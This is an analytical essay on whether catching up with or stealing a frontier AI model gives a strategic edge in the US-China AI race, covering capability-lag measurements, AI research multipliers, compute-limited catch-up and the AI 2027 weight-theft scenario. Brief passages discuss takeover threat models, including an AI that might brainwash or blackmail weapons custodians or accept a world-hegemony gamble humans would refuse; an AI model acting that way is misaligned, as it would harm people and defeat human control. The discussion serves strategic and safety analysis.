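# Whether matching or stealing a frontier AI model gives a strategic advantage in an AI race

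## Background: what an AI race is about and what can be stolen in it

An AI race is a competition among companies, and among the states behind them, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. The main contestants are a handful of American firms and their Chinese rivals. They compete to build a *frontier model*, a model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, whether or not its developer has released it. A trailing rival can catch up through its own work or by stealing what the leader has made, and analysts disagree about how much advantage either would bring. Much of the disagreement arises because some of a model's ingredients are easy to copy and others cannot be copied at all.

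### From chips to a working model

Developers build frontier models from compute, data and algorithmic insights. *Compute* is the computing power used to train models, run research experiments and operate finished models. It comes from many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but labels the figure speculative.

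In pre-training, the model learns from data that is mostly text. It predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training program slightly adjusts a vast set of internal numbers to improve later predictions. In post-training, developers refine the model on specialised examples and on practice tasks whose results a computer can check. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that gains increasingly come from post-training and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

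Training a model produces numbers called *weights*. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at about a trillion weights. Stored at one or two bytes per weight, they would make a file of one or two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, relied on this when it examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that staff downloaded the weights from a public website, ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers and reproduced Z.ai's scores on a science test and a mathematics test.

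GLM-5.2 is an *open-weight model*, meaning that its developer has published the weights, so nobody had to steal it. Closed models stay on their developers' servers, and customers reach them only through an interface that the developer controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights and pass on copies, which the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw. A developer whose closed model was stolen would be in much the same position, except that only the thief would have the stolen copy.

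*Algorithmic insights* are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, finds them spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's expertise. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. A spy may therefore steal a single insight more easily than a terabyte of weights, but will rarely know whether anything is missing from it.

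Data is as easy to copy as weights, but there is less reason to steal it. Qian points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so Chinese and American labs pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Specialised post-training data is worth more, but vendors sell it, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that a lab willing to wait some months can often buy it far more cheaply.

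Compute is the exception, because a rival has to buy, rent, smuggle or manufacture its chips. ChinaTalk uses an estimate that the top American labs have roughly sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Qian observes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn the surplus into useful computing.

*Inference* means running a model after it has been trained, and every run uses chips. In UK AISI's tests, a single simulated network attack by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85 at 100 million tokens (fragments of words). Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it.

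### The racers

The leading American developers of AI models are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from an American developer.

The Chinese competitors include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Most of the Chinese firms publish the weights of their best models and most of the American ones do not, so analysts often use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between China and the United States. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b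 and Alibaba has not published those of Qwen3-Max.

The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, described the United States as "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that every month counts. The plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition, so one of the main organizations measuring the gap is part of the US government. Beijing states its ambitions in central policy documents, and Qian warns outsiders not to mistake them for achievements.

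The size of the lead also matters in the debate about safety. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written that US companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

### Two ways to state a lead

*Capability parity* means that a rival's best model performs as well as the leader's at a given moment. A *lead* is how far ahead one side is. Testers can express the lead between the same two models as either a difference in scores or a length of time.

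CAISI's method, which comes from school examinations, treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times better odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times better odds (10 to the power 460/400), so DeepSeek V4 Pro would have about a one in fifteen chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. The gap in time was about eight months, because DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that much earlier.

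A follower's lag is the time between the earliest date on which a leading model reached a given score and the release of the follower's model with the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this measure to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of hard benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model in the week of GLM-5.2's release, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

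A lag in months therefore measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower may need much longer than that to reach the leader's current level. When the leader makes a sudden jump, the difference in scores widens immediately while the lag in months barely changes. UK AISI gives a similar caution about its own figures. The cyber skills of two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, jumped in April 2026, and a short lag behind February's models does not show whether open-weight developers can make the same jump.

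### The gap in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best models in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The gap averaged 8 points on an index that pools many benchmarks, about the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. For each day, Epoch measured the lag from the latest date on which the world's best model was not yet significantly better than that day's strongest open-weight model. This test favors the open models, because it counts one as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated resamples of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. In its comparison by country, which goes back to 2023, Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

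UK AISI's figures, from July 2026, cover only cyberattack skills. Its staff gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a model five months older. On the networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025. This range understates the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on the main network test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not the best of its time. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The four-month figure is firmer. CAISI, using different tests, also found that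 GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6, although it put the model's overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had placed above Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that visitors see. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek analysis in Spanish, concluded that K3 had practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. Part of its evidence was a trial in which seven models built an online coffee shop from the same instructions. Most scored 100% for function, so the trial is useful for comparing prices but nearly useless for ranking ability.

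A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a very different picture. In a 32-step simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 exercises in breaking into a browser component, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Both accounts can be right, because a model can reach parity on web pages without reaching it on network attacks.

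Measurements from the autumn mostly show a wider gap than Epoch's spring average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at about seven months on a visual-reasoning test about furniture assembly (23 September) and 6 to 7 months on cyber skills (16 October), where GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model. Later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. It also cited an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months as Washington tightens the rules on renting chips and American labs guard against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. The 18-point gap is not comparable with June's nine-point gap, because Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests in between.

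By contrast, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference on 9 October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The significance of such a percentage depends on the test. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.7%, both near the maximum, which left little room for a difference. On a non-public programming test, the same two models scored 41.7% and 78.0%.

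Private tests tend to show larger gaps than public ones. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer had seen, found the eight-month gap mentioned above. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models harder to the public tests. *How far behind are open models* concludes from a wider comparison that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. A fair estimate for the end of 2026 is that the best public Chinese model lags the best public American one by about half a year, somewhat less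 on public benchmarks and somewhat more on private ones.

That reading covers only public models. Leading American labs sometimes withhold their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and a model that outsiders cannot test does not get a score. Epoch AI's table lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased and leaves its index score blank. Release dates also distort the measured lag. If a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a rival finishes and releases an equal one in July, the published lag is three months but the true lag is six.

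ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's estimate of a seven-month gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. This is one analyst's estimate, and nobody outside the companies can check it. The correction will also change over time. If American labs began holding models back longer for safety testing, the published gap would shrink at first even if neither side had changed what it could build. An intruder in a developer's network could find the internal model as well as the one on sale, so the most valuable thing to steal may be months ahead of any publicly ranked model.

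## When a lead decides a race, and what parity is enough for

A lead of about half a year would matter little in most industries, but analysts who think it could settle an AI race usually have in mind a *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological or other superiority large enough to let its holder dominate the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

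The idea is easiest to picture with a single project whose AI improves itself too quickly for anyone else to respond. In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a gradual take-off, meaning a change like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, could also produce a decisive advantage. He reasoned that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country with a thirty-year technological lead over everyone else could probably have conquered them. If progress runs ten to a hundred times faster, the necessary lead shrinks in proportion, to between three years and about four months. Companies often lead their competitors by that much.

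The argument has three premises:

1. AI research becomes so fast that a few months of lead amount to a large gap in capability.
2. The leader can turn the gap into military or economic dominance before the rival catches up.
3. The leader does so.

### How six months can become five years

An *AI research multiplier* is how many times faster AI research goes with a given AI system than without it. Suppose a company is six months ahead and its newest model gives it a multiplier of ten. Over the next six months, it makes as much progress as it would in 60 months at the normal pace. The resulting gap depends on the follower's multiplier during those six months. The table gives progress in months of work at the normal pace.

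| Follower's multiplier | Follower's progress in six months | Gap after six months | Time the follower then needs to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 60 months | 60 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 54 months | 27 months |
| 5 | 30 months | 36 months | about 7 months |
| 10 | 60 months | 6 months | about 18 days |

A follower without comparable help ends up five years behind, but one that speeds up just as much at the same moment can reach the leader's position in under three weeks.

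Kokotajlo at first overlooked the second possibility. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he withdrew his original argument because it had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. He compares this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same thing happens in the example above if the follower reaches the leader's old level six months late and only then gets its own multiplier of ten. The gap stays at 60 months of normal progress, which the follower can cover in six months.

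The comparison to two identical cars holds only if each project relies on its own discoveries. Kokotajlo next considers a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries in-house and takes the other 90% from public research. Most of the acceleration then comes from research that helps both projects equally, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. He still thought a decisive advantage likely if a single company did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years.

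Short leads are therefore a worry only if the multiplier is high and the leader keeps it mostly to itself. A rival that steals the AI system behind the speed-up moves toward the bottom row of the table, but how far depends on how much computing power it has to run the copy.

### How much AI speeds up AI research today

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the race, assumes that research moves ten times as fast once AI surpasses human scientists in every field as it did at an earlier stage called the Automated Coder. It is also calibrated so that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

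Present-day estimates are much lower, and most come from people judging their own work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's engineers reported about four times. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely an overestimate. Even if it were right, research as a whole would speed up by less, because it depends on compute for experiments as well as human labour.

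The same paper asks when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. Its condition is a product of three quantities:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort, which the paper puts at about 1 because each has roughly tripled every year;
- the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index, which nobody has measured well;
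- the rise in capability from better algorithms, about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

If the product exceeds 1, the acceleration sustains itself. With the numbers filled in, that requires each extra index point to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Even if the whole fourfold gain since then were real, it would be only about 9% per point. The loop is therefore too weak to sustain itself, but the paper finds signs that it is strengthening and does not rule out the product passing 1 in the near future.

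The 9% figure also gives a rough idea of how much today's gap between leader and follower matters. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about eight index points behind the best models in the spring of 2026. At 9% a point, the better model would make research about twice as productive as the weaker one would. If a leader starts six months ahead and works at twice its follower's pace for six months, its lead grows to a year of the follower's work. That is a serious gap, though far short of five years, and it is probably an overestimate because the fourfold figure is too.

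More recent evidence suggests a larger speedup from AI. In September 2026 Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that by November the company had announced it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. The paper also cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that internal AI systems are likely contributing. This does not show that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, since more compute and more staff could explain part of the gain, and AI improves most easily on well-specified tasks.

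Better judgement about which experiments to run could also speed up research, but Cunningham and colleagues left it out of their estimate. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this skill. It finds that since GPT-5.2, the value of better choices, measured in experimental compute, has doubled with every 4.6 index points, or risen about 16% a point. The gain applies only to experiments that AI directs. By rough arithmetic, AI would have to direct experiments that account for a little under half of all research spending to lift the 9% to the 15% threshold. That share could be anywhere from under a third to most of spending, and the calculation assumes that skill on the test carries over to real laboratories.

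People still slow the process down. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so removing the wait could make those sessions at most five times faster. They also report that leading companies expect an early advantage to compound into "a durable lead in AI itself". The companies have investors to persuade, so their expectation is weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues, who have less commercial interest in the claim, reach a similar but conditional view that small differences in technical skill between developers could grow into large differences in power if acceleration became self-sustaining.

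### Whether a better model brings dominance

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare article, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that AI competition has no finish line. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but arms races have no such end because weapons developed in one country soon spread to others that can build them. They expect AI to spread even faster and give OpenAI's o1 model as an example. In September 2024, OpenAI used o1 to show that AI performs much better if it reasons at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its method, but its rivals now knew that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released a model that had mastered it.

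If research ran at ten times the normal pace, four months would contain more than three years of progress, so diffusion would protect the follower only if it sped up along with the research. Kokotajlo doubted that it would, because spies in the Industrial Revolution had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it. In an AI take-off, they might have one company and a few months. But he was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

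Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and practical manufacturing skill, and argue that AI knowledge spreads more easily, through papers, public interfaces and researchers who change employers. Their argument is persuasive for methods but less so for frontier models, which also depend on very large stocks of chips.

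Their answer to the idea of self-improving AI is weaker. They expect returns to diminish and competitors to catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves. The disagreement is about whether progress levels off, because if it doesn't, a follower that starts six months late stays six months late.

A temporary lead could also be enough. Arbel and Tokson themselves say that a country could achieve a lasting victory only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or credibly threatening annihilation. People who fear a decisive strategic advantage fear exactly this, and the lead would have to last only until the leader had done one of these things. It is still unclear whether the leader could do any of them.

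In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon stresses that ideas first have to become equipment. If an AI devised a brilliant way to run drone swarms, someone would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of design decisions and train the armed forces. Much of that work requires getting people with conflicting interests to cooperate, and greater intelligence does not remove the conflict.

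Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that countries overtook their rivals in past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies such as electricity widely, and that inventing them first mattered less. Adoption of AI has been slow so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Ding's argument counts strongly against the idea that the best model brings economic dominance within months. It applies less to a narrow breakthrough in, for example, cyberattack, which a small team can use without waiting for the rest of the economy.

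Whether a lead decides a race also depends on the leader's size. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a thousandfold rise in productivity. He thought a state was more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than the firm was to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. He later agreed that a major power, as opposed to a company, could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

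Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle for a major power. Fearon argues that to overcome this obstacle, AI would have to give its owner either a first strike that disarms the enemy or a nearly perfect defence, and he considers both unlikely. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse as a whole. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs that were smuggled in or delivered by underwater drone.

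His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it can neither safely invade North Korea nor make it give up its weapons. He writes that an intense conflict between nuclear powers works like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker.

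Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons. His claim covers only the conquest of nuclear states and threats to their vital interests, not countries without nuclear weapons or territory at the margins. He allows, for instance, that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. His argument also depends on defenders having time to adapt, and a very fast take-off would give them less. Even so, better AI does not remove the difficulty of an operation that nobody can test, and a lead of months looks far too short to overcome it.

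### Whether the leader would use its advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is only the ability to achieve domination. Kokotajlo notes that its holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail. The usual historical example is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945. One participant in KatjaGrace's reading group suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and chose not to. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of vast territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that the few available bombs would not have crippled it. Neither account supports the case for a decisive AI lead, because in the first the leader held back and in the second the monopoly was not decisive.

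A third participant, drawing on Bostrom, pointed out that human leaders would probably refuse a gamble with equal chances of world hegemony and destruction, while an AI without their caution might accept it. American restraint after 1945 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the AI itself made the decision.

A lead in AI can cause a war that the leader could not win. In other chapters of the volume that contains Fearon's, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage warn that a state might attack first if it merely believed that its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Some strategists propose making sabotage of AI projects a standing form of deterrence.

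### What parity achieves

A racer may want to dominate the others, to stop anyone from dominating it, or to have the most people use its technology.

Parity is not enough for domination. A state that catches up by stealing the leader's best model has only removed the leader's advantage. To dominate, it would have to pull ahead through its own research, keep its advances from its rivals and find a way around their nuclear forces.

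A state that only wants to avoid domination needs no more than parity, and often less. North Korea is far weaker than the United States, yet its nuclear weapons deter an invasion. For a state without nuclear weapons, the tolerable lag depends on how quickly the leader could strike. Suppose that each side needs a year to turn an idea into a working weapon and that the follower gets the idea six months late. The leader then has the weapon to itself for six months and must win in that time. Faster factories would help the follower shorten that period. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* notes that Chinese firms already lead in drones, so an American lead in models need not become an equal lead in equipment.

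Parity also has to last. If a thief matches the leader today but its research runs at half the leader's pace, it will be three months behind after six months. To stay level, it needs either continued access to the leader's new models or comparable research speed. A thief also has good reason to hide what it took, and a leader that wrongly believes it is far ahead may attempt something it would not risk against a known equal.

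Parity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching the most users. Arbel and Tokson point out that users care about cost, speed, style and reliability as well as capability. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, argues that China and the United States are running different races in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), his testimony of 30 April to a US congressional commission. He says American companies pursue the most capable AI at any cost, while Chinese developers pursue reach by giving away models that are good enough for many purposes. Large American companies use these models because they can run them on their own servers.

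The Chinese government's actions partly support him. It blocks American AI services, and a week before the testimony the US commerce secretary told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the advanced chips Washington had recently cleared for sale. A government trying to reach the frontier as fast as possible would probably have bought them. Developers outside China have also adopted Chinese models. Just Security reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and that developers have built more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. But many downloads never lead to a product or a sale.

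There are good reasons to doubt that the two races are so different. The United States also wants reach, and its AI Action Plan states that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". China also works hard for capability. Lohn calls its incentives mixed and lists smuggled chips worth billions of dollars, programmes to recruit foreign researchers, and complaints from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about distillation. The short lag of Chinese models would also be surprising if their makers cared little about the frontier. And Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private, as an American company would. Giving models away may be the best strategy for firms that lack the chips to lead, in which case they could stop once they have enough. Lohn's description fits what Chinese companies sell today better than what the Chinese state would do with a chance to lead.

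These aims also affect what is worth stealing. A company that wants users gains little from a secret copy of an American model, because it cannot sell or publish the copy without exposing the theft. A government worried about domination gains much more. Lohn notes that Anthropic did not let outsiders try its Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to learn what it can do.

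## The same model on unequal computing power

A thief that copies the leader's weights gets an equally capable model, but the theft does not change how much compute each side has. The side with more compute can run more copies of the model and more of the experiments that lead to the next one.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional month-by-month forecast in which a leading American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. In June 2027 OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its best model, which write and test code, and another 25% to run experiments. Most of the rest goes to training, producing training data and serving customers.

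Suppose a thief has the same model and half of OpenBrain's compute. If it divides its compute the same way, it gets 125,000 copies and half as many experiments. If it runs 250,000 copies to match OpenBrain, they take up 12% of its compute, which leaves 19% for experiments out of the same 31% research budget. That is about 38% of the experiments OpenBrain runs. A thief with a fifth of OpenBrain's compute would need 30% of it for the copies, leaving almost nothing for experiments.

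Researchers need experiments because they can rarely tell in advance which ideas will work, and the value of some ideas becomes clear only in large training runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments.

### A simple model of catching up

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. The leader needs T months to build its next generation of model. The thief has the same weights, the same methods and equally good staff, but only a share s of the leader's compute. It then needs

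T × s^(−a) months,

where a says how strongly the pace of research depends on compute. If a is 1, half the compute means half the pace. If a is 0, compute makes no difference. If a is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its pace, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes.

If a leader needs six months, a thief with a fifth of its compute needs 6 × 5 = 30 months when a is 1, and 6 × √5, or about 13 months, when a is 0.5. The table gives the thief's time in months for other cases, again with T = 6.

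| Thief's share of the leader's compute | a = 0.25 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| One fifth | 9 | 13 | 30 |
| One tenth | 11 | 19 | 60 |
| One sixteenth | 12 | 24 | 96 |

In every case, parity lasts six months, until the leader finishes its next model. With a fifth of the leader's compute and a = 0.5, the thief matches that model after 13 months, but by then the leader has finished another one. The thief falls seven months further behind with each generation.

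But a thief with continuing access lags only by the time each theft takes. If a theft takes two months and the leader needs six months per generation, the thief is level with the leader for four months out of every six, even if it has little compute for research. Faster progress makes a stolen model more valuable but also shortens its useful life. If AI speeds up research so much that the leader needs only two months per generation, each stolen copy is out of date when it arrives.

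The model has an obvious weakness: it assumes the thief learns nothing from the leader after the theft, but real followers keep learning from leaders. In the model, at a = 0.5, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute works at about a third of the leader's pace and falls about eight months further behind every year. Chinese developers have had roughly that disadvantage in compute, yet Epoch AI finds that their lag has stayed about constant. A real thief that lost its access would therefore probably fall back to the lag it had before the theft, about half a year today, and might stay there.

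### If labour is the bottleneck

The model would also be misleading if researchers' ideas, rather than chips, limited progress. The thief's staff might be as good as the leader's, or better. As long as people do the thinking, having less computing power puts the thief at a disadvantage only in experiments, so a is fairly small.

A labour bottleneck helps the thief only while the labour is human, because AI labour also runs on compute. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiments. A thief with a fifth of the leader's compute and the same number of human researchers would run a fifth of the experiments and work at 45% of the leader's pace. If copies of the model replaced the researchers on both sides, the thief would also have a fifth of the labour, and its pace would fall to 20% of the leader's. Automating research therefore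 raises a from 0.5 to 1.

Extra copies may add little, however, because many would have the same ideas or wait for the same experiments. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* considers a thousandfold increase in research staff, all as good as the best human researchers, with no increase in compute. Its model gives a speed-up of only 25 times. The paper concludes that even two to four times as much human talent as the United States would give China almost no advantage.

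Their own figure suggests that it would matter somewhat. If a thousandfold rise in labour gives a 25-fold speed-up, then with a constant exponent a fourfold rise would nearly double the pace. That is an overestimate, because the thousandfold workforce is also more skilled, but some speed-up would remain. China's advantage in talent is only an assumption made for the sake of argument, since American companies recruit worldwide.

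### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to work out the effects of a single model theft. Its authors chose 2027 as the most likely year for the key events, although their median estimates were later, and they have since moved those estimates later still.

In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. According to the scenario's footnotes, this equals the combined power of three million Nvidia H100 chips, twice as much as a year earlier. Huawei makes a little over half of the new compute, smugglers bring in 30%, and legal imports supply the rest. China's best developer, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The government then begins to merge the country's AI companies into a single project led by DeepCent and sends more than 80% of new chips to one huge site at a nuclear power plant.

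In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies already collect OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, but stealing the weights is harder, and they may get only one chance. Beijing decides to wait for a better model than Agent-1, which OpenBrain already uses. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research, and in February China steals it. OpenBrain notices the theft the same morning. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has cut the main site off from outside networks.

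DeepCent still has only half of OpenBrain's compute, and its chips are of several kinds that do not work together easily. Within a month or two, Agent-2's work on the software brings DeepCent's use of its chips almost up to American standards. A stolen model can thus help the thief use its compute more efficiently, an effect the simple model above leaves out.

Meanwhile, OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March, which quadruples the pace of its algorithmic research. The multiplier reaches ten by June and is 25 in August. By then OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute, and American companies together have 70%. DeepCent has 10% and a multiplier of ten, and is two months behind. Counterintelligence officers have caught China's last spy in OpenBrain, so DeepCent must now train its own models.

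The theft helps China cut its lag from six months to two, but those two months contain far more progress than the original six did. If OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 during that time, OpenBrain made algorithmic progress that would take 20 to 50 months at the normal human pace. DeepCent, with a multiplier of 10, would need two to five months to make the same progress. By September, OpenBrain's multiplier is 50.

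Compute is the main reason the United States stays ahead. AI Futures Project supports this claim by comparing the largest project on each side. It estimates that China has 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of that, or 10% of the world total, into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20% of the world total. The American lead is modest because the country's compute is split among rival companies, and it would be far larger if they pooled it. In the project's scenario, the White House considers forcing weaker companies to hand over their data centres to OpenBrain, the leading American company, which would raise its share from 20% to 50%.

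The group limits this argument to the near future. It expects China to make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if Washington keeps enforcing its controls loosely, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if AI does not begin to speed up research dramatically until the 2030s.

### Would China steal only once?

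Some readers of the scenario found it implausible that the weights would be stolen only once. They argued that a state that already had informants inside OpenBrain and understood its systems would steal the weights again and also train its own models on OpenBrain's outputs.

One of the authors replied that whether to include a second theft had been a toss-up. They left it out because the US government could quickly make another theft much harder, and because China was only two or three months behind and had little to gain. The footnotes explain the first reason. Agent-3 is about ten terabytes, and once OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, another theft like the first would take more than three months.

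The claim that China had little to gain is hard to accept, because the scenario's own Chinese leaders believe that small differences in AI capability will soon mean critical gaps in military capability. Even a slow theft would have been useful, since a three-month operation that began in March would have given China Agent-3 in June, three months before OpenBrain had Agent-4.

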